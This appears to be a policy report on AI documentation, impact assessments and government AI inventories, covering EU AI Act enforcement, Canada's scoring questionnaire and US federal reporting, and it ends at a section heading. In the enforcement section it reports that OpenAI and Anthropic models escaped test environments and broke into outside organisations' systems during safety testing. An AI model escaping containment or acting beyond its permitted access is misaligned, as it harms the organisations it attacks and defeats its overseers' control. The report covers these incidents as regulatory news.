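The training summary is the only one of the three documents for general-purpose models that is public. Its template has three sections, which cover the provider and model, the sources of the data, and how the provider dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* explains that the provider has to publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model. The provider can give less detail about licensed data than about data scraped from the web.

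The summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, particularly over copyright and personal data. A summary that named the websites a company scraped, and the software it used to scrape them, would tell an illustrator more than OpenAI's Californian summary does and help her block that software in future.

Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an extensive search had found only five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. By 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, the lab where Blankvoort and Pandit work had found 39. The number probably rose partly because enforcement was approaching, though companies had also released more models by then.

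AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most summaries received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. None named the websites the company had scraped, although the template requires domain names. Most companies that used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, did not say which version they used, so readers could not check whether a given page was included. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it used them for the model in question.

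The summaries were also hard to find. The lab came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident, and OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. Google covered whole families of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries that showed differences between related models. MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary.

The lab's figure of 20 missing summaries is less certain, because companies and researchers can disagree about what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modest adaptation of Luna, one summary might be enough. The lab's grades also come from its own framework of 242 measures, which the Commission has not adopted, although outsiders can see that a list of websites is missing without using that framework.

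Companies may face little scrutiny of whether their training data summaries are accurate. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit the content in detail, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

### Why most of the documentation is confidential

The technical files are compulsory but not public because they serve as evidence for regulators. The Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

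The main argument for keeping the file confidential is that its details would help competitors copy a model or tool. Annex IV also covers cybersecurity measures, and attackers could exploit a public description of them. Companies might write less candidly about weaknesses if they expected journalists and opposing lawyers to read the file.

The main argument for publication is that the people with the most reason to check a system cannot see the evidence. An applicant whom Norvale's tool ranked low has no access to the accuracy figures for her age group. A regulator with few staff may never request the file, but outsiders might spot an error if it were published. Copyright holders make a similar case about training data. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* describes a conflict over the summary template between copyright holders and developers, who have become more reluctant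 to disclose their data.

The argument for confidentiality is strong for cybersecurity measures and detailed designs but weak for test results. Norvale could publish its error rate for applicants over fifty without helping a rival build the same tool. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long accounts of their models' failures while keeping their architecture and training methods secret. A public version of the high-risk file could likewise include test results and omit detailed designs and cybersecurity measures, but the Act does not require one, only a short entry in the EU database of high-risk systems.

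### The 2026 delay and relief for smaller firms

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these dates when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
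| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties extend to general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus also allows "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees, to provide the contents of Annex IV in a simplified way, as small and medium-sized firms already could. The European Commission must create a form for this, and notified bodies must accept it. Norvale would still have to cover every part of the annex, so the saving will depend on how much detail the form requires.

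When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that the high-risk requirements would cost a provider €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate predates the final text and covers all the high-risk requirements, not just technical documentation. Much of the cost does not depend on how many customers a provider has, so it is a heavier burden for providers with few customers.

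The Commission argued that the delay was necessary because technical standards and guidance were late. A provider that follows official standards can list them in its technical file, but one without standards to follow must describe in detail how it met each requirement. Without the delay, Norvale might have written a long explanation in 2026 and then replaced it once the standards appeared.

The 16-month delay can also seem cosmetic, since companies must still prepare all nine parts of the file. It does little for those that object to the paperwork itself. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force.

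The delay could do harm even after it ends, because private companies can keep using unchanged systems that predate the rules. Another 16 months' worth of hiring tools, credit scoring systems and similar systems can enter the market, and some may never need technical documentation. Late standards justified some delay, but the EU could still have required documentation for these systems at a later date, as it did for older general-purpose models.

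### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand a general-purpose model's documentation, evaluate the model, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems, but if a model's developer sold a hiring tool built on that model, the AI Office would generally supervise the tool as well.

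A request for documents must include a deadline and a warning about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 91*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, far above California's $1 million per violation. Norvale can also complain to the AI Office if the laboratory fails to provide required information.

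The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether those companies have since published summaries.

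The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic began with incidents during safety testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

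In October, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). It received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It has not fined either company.

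The companies may have a legal defence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, although this exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's argument that the Act does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. This reading makes sense as policy, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. Its legal basis is weaker, because the exemption depends on when the testing takes place and does not mention its consequences.

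## Impact assessments: how they are scored and who must do them

A system's provider writes its technical file, but the organisation that uses the system usually does the impact assessment. Canada's federal departments have had to assess their automated decision systems since April 2020. The government publishes the scoring rules, and departments must publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can see how the method works and where it goes wrong.

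### Canada's questionnaire

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire that departments complete under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal government rule. The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning an official decision, such as granting a visa, that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, and it covers simple rule-based software as well as AI.

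About 97 federal institutions have to follow the directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The guide's examples include a tool that screens résumés to choose candidates for interview, so a department that bought Norvale's tool would have to assess it. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that governs it. National security systems are exempt too, though the guide encourages departments to apply as much of the directive to them as they safely can.

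A department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the later version. The current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to mitigate it.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
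|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, legal authority, effects on disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who developed it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it changes with use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, and how reversible they are | 20 | 52 |
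| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total for risk | | 65 | 169 |
| Consultation | Whom the department consulted and when | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| Total for mitigation | | 41 | 77 |

The risk points add up to a raw score. The tool deducts 15% from that score if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise. It then converts the result into a percentage of the maximum, which puts the system at one of four levels. The level determines many of the department's duties.

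| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Who may decide | Notice to the public | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system alone | Plain-language notice | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A person makes the final decision | Notice and a published description | Head of the department |
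| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person makes the final decision | Notice and a published description | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

These duties come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At every level, the department must also test for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025. An earlier draft, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), added notices at level I and approval by an assistant deputy minister at levels I and II. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a software firm that helps departments with assessments, lists a higher approver for level II, the deputy minister who heads the department.

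### How one point can change the level

Suppose a Canadian department wants to use Norvale's tool, and its answers to the risk questions score 98 of the 169 points. That is 58%, which puts the tool at level III. If the department earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79.2%), the score stays at 58%. If it earns 62 (80.5%), the score falls by 15% to 49.3%, and the tool drops to level II.

That one point determines whether a person has to make the final decision on each applicant, as level III requires, or the tool can reject applicants by itself, as level II allows. At level II, the department also would not need its head's approval under the 2023 text.

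The deduction changes the level only for systems that score a little above a level boundary. Raw scores from 51% to about 58% fall from level III to level II, and those from 76% to about 88% fall from level IV to level III. A system at 65% falls to about 55% and stays at level III.

Rewarding safeguards can benefit applicants, because an official who needs one more point might add a record of each decision or a better appeals process. But the department can also earn the points with safeguards that do not replace the ones it gives up. For instance, careful records of where the training data came from will not help an applicant whom the tool misjudged and whose application nobody read.

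Consultation carries little weight in this calculation. A department that consulted nobody could still earn all 67 points for its other safeguards, which is 87% of the mitigation total and enough for the full deduction. It would, however, have less room to lose points on those other safeguards.

The instructions also give departments a lower risk score for not knowing about a risk, because officials who do not know the answer to a question are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. A department with 90 risk points (53%) would be at level III, but if it did not know the answers to questions worth six of those points, it would have 84 (49.7%) and be at level II. This matters most for purchased software, because the vendor may not have explained how it works. The same instruction benefits the public on the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard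 it cannot confirm. The Secretariat could fix the problem with the risk questions by giving unknown answers the highest score, which would also give departments a reason to press vendors for information.

### Officials who score their own projects

The officials who complete the questionnaire usually want the project to go ahead. They can see which level their answers produce, and they know that a lower level means less work. They can reach a lower level without lying, because some answers, such as whether a harm is easy to reverse, are partly a matter of judgement, and someone who believes in a project will tend to choose the milder answer.

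Expert review is the main check on this. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers start by comparing the answers with the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work, and must disclose any conflict of interest. A reviewer who followed the guide closely could well catch a department that had distorted its answers to reach 62 points.

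The weak point is level I, which requires no reviewer. If a department understates the risks enough to reach that level, no expert has to look at its answers. When a review is required, the department chooses the reviewers and supplies most of their evidence, and the reviewers do not have to repeat its tests.

Other designs rely less on the department's own score. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a proposal that legislators could adopt, provides for an expert audit and a supervisory authority. It also lists systems that always need an assessment. A list is cruder than a score, but officials cannot exempt a listed system by changing an answer.

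Departments face little outside pressure to get the level right. The Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that breaks the directive, and Mabkhout notes in a legal analysis that such directives lack a truly binding legal status. Someone who had worked on the directive told Canadian legislators that people had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca). Even an official trying to answer honestly may therefore be unsure whether a safeguard is good enough to count.

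### What Canada has published

Early press coverage reported a single submission. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later reported 18 published assessments, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024, more than four years after departments had to start complying.

Departments have added others since. The Open Government Portal, the government's site for public data, lists one from August 2025 on facial recognition for passports. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026), published in March 2026, covers an assistant for staff who handle pay cases. Earlier entries cover the sorting of visa applications and a trial of Knockri, a staffing tool. Several of these systems affect people's livelihoods or their right to travel, so departments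 do assess consequential software.

The share of systems these assessments cover is hard to estimate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the federal AI register of November 2025, which lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. Twenty-two assessments would be about 5% of that number, but this is not a compliance rate because the two counts are more than a year apart, many AI systems play no part in decisions about people, and the directive also covers rule-based software that may not appear in the register.

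Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use. Such systems may still need an assessment, because they can influence decisions about the public, as when an officer reads a tool's summary of a benefit claim. Das and colleagues' list of what each entry contains does not include whether the system has an assessment. While the register was still a proposal, Scassa recommended in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that it link each system to its assessment. She noted that all the assessments were meant to be on the portal and that some were. With such links, anyone could count the systems that had no published assessment.

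The portal shows when a department released an assessment but not when it began using the system, so lateness is also easier to see for the programme as a whole than for any one system. The government tightened the timing in 2023. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), departments must now publish the assessment and the reviewers' findings before launch, and the directive also covers internal services. *SCITUS* (2026) reports that after the June 2025 amendments, departments had another year, until 24 June 2026, to bring existing systems into line.

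The government reviews the directive regularly, and the complaints have been fairly consistent. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that participants asked for stronger oversight, a public register, and better assessments that were easier to find. They also wanted the government to examine whether the existing requirements worked. Button reports that reviews have criticised the directive for lacking independent enforcement and for letting departments set their own impact levels.

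Some of this led to changes. The government launched the register in 2025, and the fourth review produced the June 2025 amendments. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes more detailed questions about systems and their effects. The questionnaire has grown by about a quarter since an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Departments must now disclose more, but they still do their own scoring.

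### Duties outside Canada

#### The European Union

From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will apply to the city council's fundamental rights impact assessment of Norvale's tool. The council would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool may affect and what harm they could suffer. It would also have to explain how staff will oversee the tool and what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then have to send the results to the national authority.

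Article 27 has no points or levels, so assessors are not tempted to aim for 62 points, but no finding automatically triggers a stricter safeguard either. The council could identify a serious risk to older applicants, describe a weak response to it and still have completed its assessment. The authority would then have to decide whether the council had broken another rule.

Councils that buy the same tool could share some of the work, because Article 27 lets a deployer rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. The Netherlands has piloted its own method, the FRAIA, with public bodies. The Dutch government's *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommends more coordination when municipalities use the same algorithms. It also recommends exploring how the FRAIA could fit Article 27 and clarifying how it relates to other assessments.

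#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required private companies to conduct annual impact assessments of high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Critics said that these duties would stifle innovation. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the Act was due to take effect on 30 June, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026).

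Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to assess a tool's impact on people. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Developers must still give deployers technical documentation on what a tool can do and what it is for, and must keep records for three years, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

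Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. No company ever had to comply with the repealed law, so the episode provides no evidence of what annual assessments would have cost or prevented, but it does show how easily legislators can remove the requirement. US federal agencies still have to assess their high-impact uses of AI.

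#### South Korea and the international methods

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 35, a company that offers a product or service using "high-impact" AI, the Korean equivalent of high-risk, should make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand, but is not strictly required to do so. Public bodies that want high-impact AI must give priority to products that have an assessment, which gives companies an incentive to carry one out.

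HUDERIA is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU. An expert committee decided to develop a method after a feasibility study in December 2020, and the organisation adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. Users first analyse the context to decide how much work a system needs. They then involve the people it may affect, assess how serious and likely the harms are, and plan how to reduce them. HUDERIA supports the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which requires member states to manage such risks but leaves them free to use another method.

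ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, covers when an organisation should assess an AI system, what to record and how to fit the assessment into its other procedures. It contains only guidance, so a company cannot be certified as meeting it.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who assesses | When | Does the public see it? | Are affected people consulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
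| Canada | In force | Department that uses the system | At the start of design and before use | Yes | Worth up to 10 of 77 mitigation points |
| EU, Article 27 | Applies from December 2027 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use | Summary only, from public bodies | No duty |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Repealed before it took effect | Deployer | Every year | No duty to publish | No duty |
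| South Korea | In force; assessment is a duty of effort | Company that offers high-impact AI | Before offering it | No duty to publish | No duty |
| HUDERIA | Voluntary | Any public body or company | Throughout the system's life | User decides | Yes, as a step in the method |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | Developer or user of the system | When the organisation chooses | Organisation decides | Organisation decides |

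Reisman and colleagues' 2018 proposal for public agencies included public comment and a way to challenge a poor assessment. Lawmakers have mostly adopted the self-assessment part. Only HUDERIA makes consulting affected people a separate step, and it is voluntary.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

The lack of consultation matters because whoever writes the questions also decides which effects count. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish impacts from harms. A harm is what happens to someone, such as losing a job or being humiliated. An impact is what an institution chooses to measure in place of the harm. Such measures are necessary because nobody can record every harm, but an organisation can score well on them while people are still being harmed. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want the people at risk to help define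 the measures.

In an example from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a company might require that its face recognition system's accuracy differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. The company could meet that target and still know nothing about the distress of a woman the system repeatedly fails to recognise, or about any money she loses as a result.

Canada's points system contains choices of the same kind. Questions about data are worth 55 points and questions about impact 52, so a system's data counts for slightly more than its effects on people. A system with the worst possible answers to every question about the decision and its impact would score 60 points, or 36% of the points available. Those answers alone would put it at level II, where software could make the decision without a person. A real system that dangerous would almost certainly score more points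 elsewhere, but it would need another 27 to reach level III. People who could lose a home or an income because of the system might well weight the questions differently.

A standard questionnaire is practical. A department without specialist staff can complete it, and because every department answers the same questions, outsiders can compare a visa system with a pay assistant answer by answer. They can also see the scoring rules and argue for better ones, which would be much harder with a long consultant's report whose method was unique to the project. Asking affected people to define impacts from scratch for every system would take time and money, and the results might be impossible to compare. It would also be unclear who should speak for the thousands of people who might apply for a visa.

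The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* argues similarly for starting with an imperfect tool. The institute, a British research organisation, trialled impact assessments with the health service's AI laboratory. It considers them a useful step from general principles to practice but accepts that wider use raises further questions.

The argument about comparison is stronger for individual answers than for total scores, because two systems can both score 45% when one handles a great deal of sensitive data for a minor decision and the other handles little data for a serious one. Scores from different editions of the questionnaire are not strictly comparable either, because the questions have changed. Canada could keep the questionnaire and still address much of the criticism by consulting affected people on the weights when it revises the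 tool, instead of on every project. It could also put a system at level III, whatever its total score, if certain answers are given, such as a severe and irreversible effect on someone's rights.

*Assembling Accountability* (2023), from the American research institute Data & Society, sets out ten components for judging an assessment process. It lists impact separately from harms and redress. The distinction is useful for Canada, where a department can describe an impact accurately without offering any remedy to the person affected.

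Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, is more concerned with the organisations that carry out assessments. In *An Institutional View* (2021), he identifies two aims. The first is to make developers think about social effects while they can still change the design. The second is to record what they decided and why, so that others can hold them to account and lawmakers can write better rules later. Selbst expects the first aim to be harder to achieve because companies want to avoid liability and make money, but he thinks the records can be useful even if compliance is imperfect.

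Experience with older kinds of assessment supports his doubts about early influence. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, cites research finding that officials in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start assessing new regulations late in the process. The review also suggests that officials often do the minimum. Canada sensibly requires departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of design, but they only have to publish the final version. If they published the first one too, readers could see whether departments had responded to an early warning by changing the design or only by changing their answers.

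## Government inventories and registers of AI systems

Canada publishes its AI register and its impact assessments separately, so readers have to match the two themselves. In the US, each civilian federal agency publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses, which must also state whether the agency has assessed the impact of the riskiest ones.

### What an agency has to list

President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress required them by law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the detailed rules. The current ones are in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

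Each entry describes one specific purpose for which an agency uses AI, so the same product can appear several times. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has up to 23 fields for an ordinary entry. The agency explains what problem the AI should solve and what it produces, and gives the vendor and the starting date. It also describes the data behind the model, lists any demographic characteristics used as inputs, and links to any public privacy assessment. Uses still in development and those dropped since the agency's last inventory also need entries. For 20 common office uses, such as summarising reports or writing code, the agency only has to confirm that the use exists.

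The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories. The Defense Department must still follow the memorandum's rules on risky uses of AI outside national security systems, but the public has no inventory of those uses. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research, but they must list research that aims to produce a tool for their own use or that already influences decisions about individuals. Canada's directive covers software that only follows rules written by people, but the memorandum's definition of AI excludes it.

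An agency may withhold all or part of an entry for reasons such as those in the freedom of information law, but not to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or a violation of law.

### How a use becomes high-impact

Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact, with or without human oversight, if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use qualify, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must then publish a summary of the decision and its justification, as far as law and policy allow.

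If a federal agency bought Norvale's hiring tool, it would have to presume that the tool was high-impact. It could still argue otherwise, on the grounds that its recruiters read every application and treat the ranking as a minor input. The European Commission rejects that kind of argument for tools that rank candidates, but the US government's personnel office is more receptive. In August 2026 it told agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026).

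In the 2025 inventory, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided that they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Their reasoning was inconsistent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares two parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) exempted uses whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) noted that the output of its uses was not the *sole* basis but kept the high-impact label. Two Justice Department offices reached opposite conclusions about what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

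Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to judge whether the AI is part of the decision at all. But that test would also cover a lot of harmless software, such as a search engine that finds a case file. The existing test concentrates effort on the tools that matter most, but agencies can rarely measure how much weight an official gives to a score. The agency making the judgement would also have to do the extra work if a tool met the test.

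The Biden administration had a category similar to high-impact, for uses that affected rights or safety. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. It found that 175 uses in the old category became high-impact and 32 did not, while eight uses from outside it gained the label. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 included a tool that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency.

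According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) marked just two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 23% of uses at DHS, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). HHS also dropped the stricter label from a system that analyses data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. Some of its uses may well be routine office work, but it is hard to believe that almost none of a health department's AI affects anyone's health or rights. The HHS inspector general opened an audit of the department's AI governance in July 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS OIG launches audit of department's AI governance framework*.

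### What a high-impact use must have

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before deployment; if the vendor keeps the model closed, query it or have the vendor run the agency's test data |
| Impact assessment | Complete it before deployment and update it periodically |
| Monitoring | Look for harm to performance, security, privacy and civil rights |
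| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage the risks |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

The impact assessment covers the AI's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The assessment produces no score, and the memorandum does not require agencies to publish it, whereas Canadian departments must publish theirs. Readers of the inventory see only nine extra fields for each deployed high-impact use, most of them multiple-choice questions, such as whether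 the agency has completed an impact assessment.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, but should still follow the practices where practicable.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular use, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that it is still valid, and publish a summary with the reasons. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish the number of requirements it has waived.

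### What the 2025 count measures

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, of which 445 (12%) are high-impact. The VA has 215 of these. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, but Brookings and FedScoop put it at about 70%.

The difference comes from the 2024 total. Government Executive started from 1,757 uses, which appears to be an early count. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a federal web page on the 2024 inventory, gives "over 1700" as of 16 December 2024. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives a final total of 2,133. Growth from 2,133 to 3,611 is 69%, which is the better figure because it compares the completed inventories for both years.

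Even the 69% figure overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA had not made major changes to its strategy or its use of AI. It had started to list research and development uses it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51%, and other agencies may have changed their reporting too.

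An entry does not necessarily mean that an agency is using the AI. About 9% of the 2025 entries were for retired uses, and nearly 60% of the uses whose stage Brookings could determine were pilots or still in development. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages as AI uses, while others did not. The inventories omit AI that the Department of Government Efficiency introduced.

Federal agencies' AI inventories used to be worse. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. In 2024, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed by the Department of Homeland Security was also not AI.

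The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency showed GAO an internal list of 21 uses from 2024. SBA officials said the agency had since dropped or paused each of them, or had never deployed it. OMB's instructions require agencies to list recently retired uses and those still in development, so having no active uses would not have excused SBA from reporting.

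### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had faced a similar deadline under the Biden administration, whose rules required safeguards for risky uses by 1 December 2024. According to the CIO Council, 206 of the 227 uses then classed as risky received an extension of up to a year. The most common reasons included unfinished impact assessments and independent evaluations.

FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies how they had prepared for the new AI risk management deadline and checked the agencies' updated inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

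| Agency | Situation shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use, which removes personal information from files, complied; had paused or ended any use that did not |
| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but had not finished the monitoring plan or the independent review |
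| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for two other uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot tools |
| General Services Administration | Published its inventory late and without risk levels; had not ended any use |
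| Homeland Security, Justice, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | No public update |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | Had not identified any high-impact uses |

The VA's result is the most substantial because it had by far the most high-impact uses. NASA's and the State Department's updates are less convincing because their inventories contain gaps.

A general office assistant such as Copilot is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so the Energy Department's reclassification may have corrected a mistake. But when an agency changes a label just as the requirements fall due, readers need a good explanation to tell whether it is fixing an error or avoiding the requirements. An agency that finds no high-impact uses can also be wrong. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that SBA's inspector general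 told the agency in September 2026 that it needed better classifications for such uses.

Waivers were rare. The only one FedScoop described was also at the Energy Department, which had waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not need the waiver because it had not classed the tool as high-impact. Agencies also do not need a waiver if they reclassify a use or return it to a pilot, which may be why there were so few.

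### The finding that 85% of entries were incomplete

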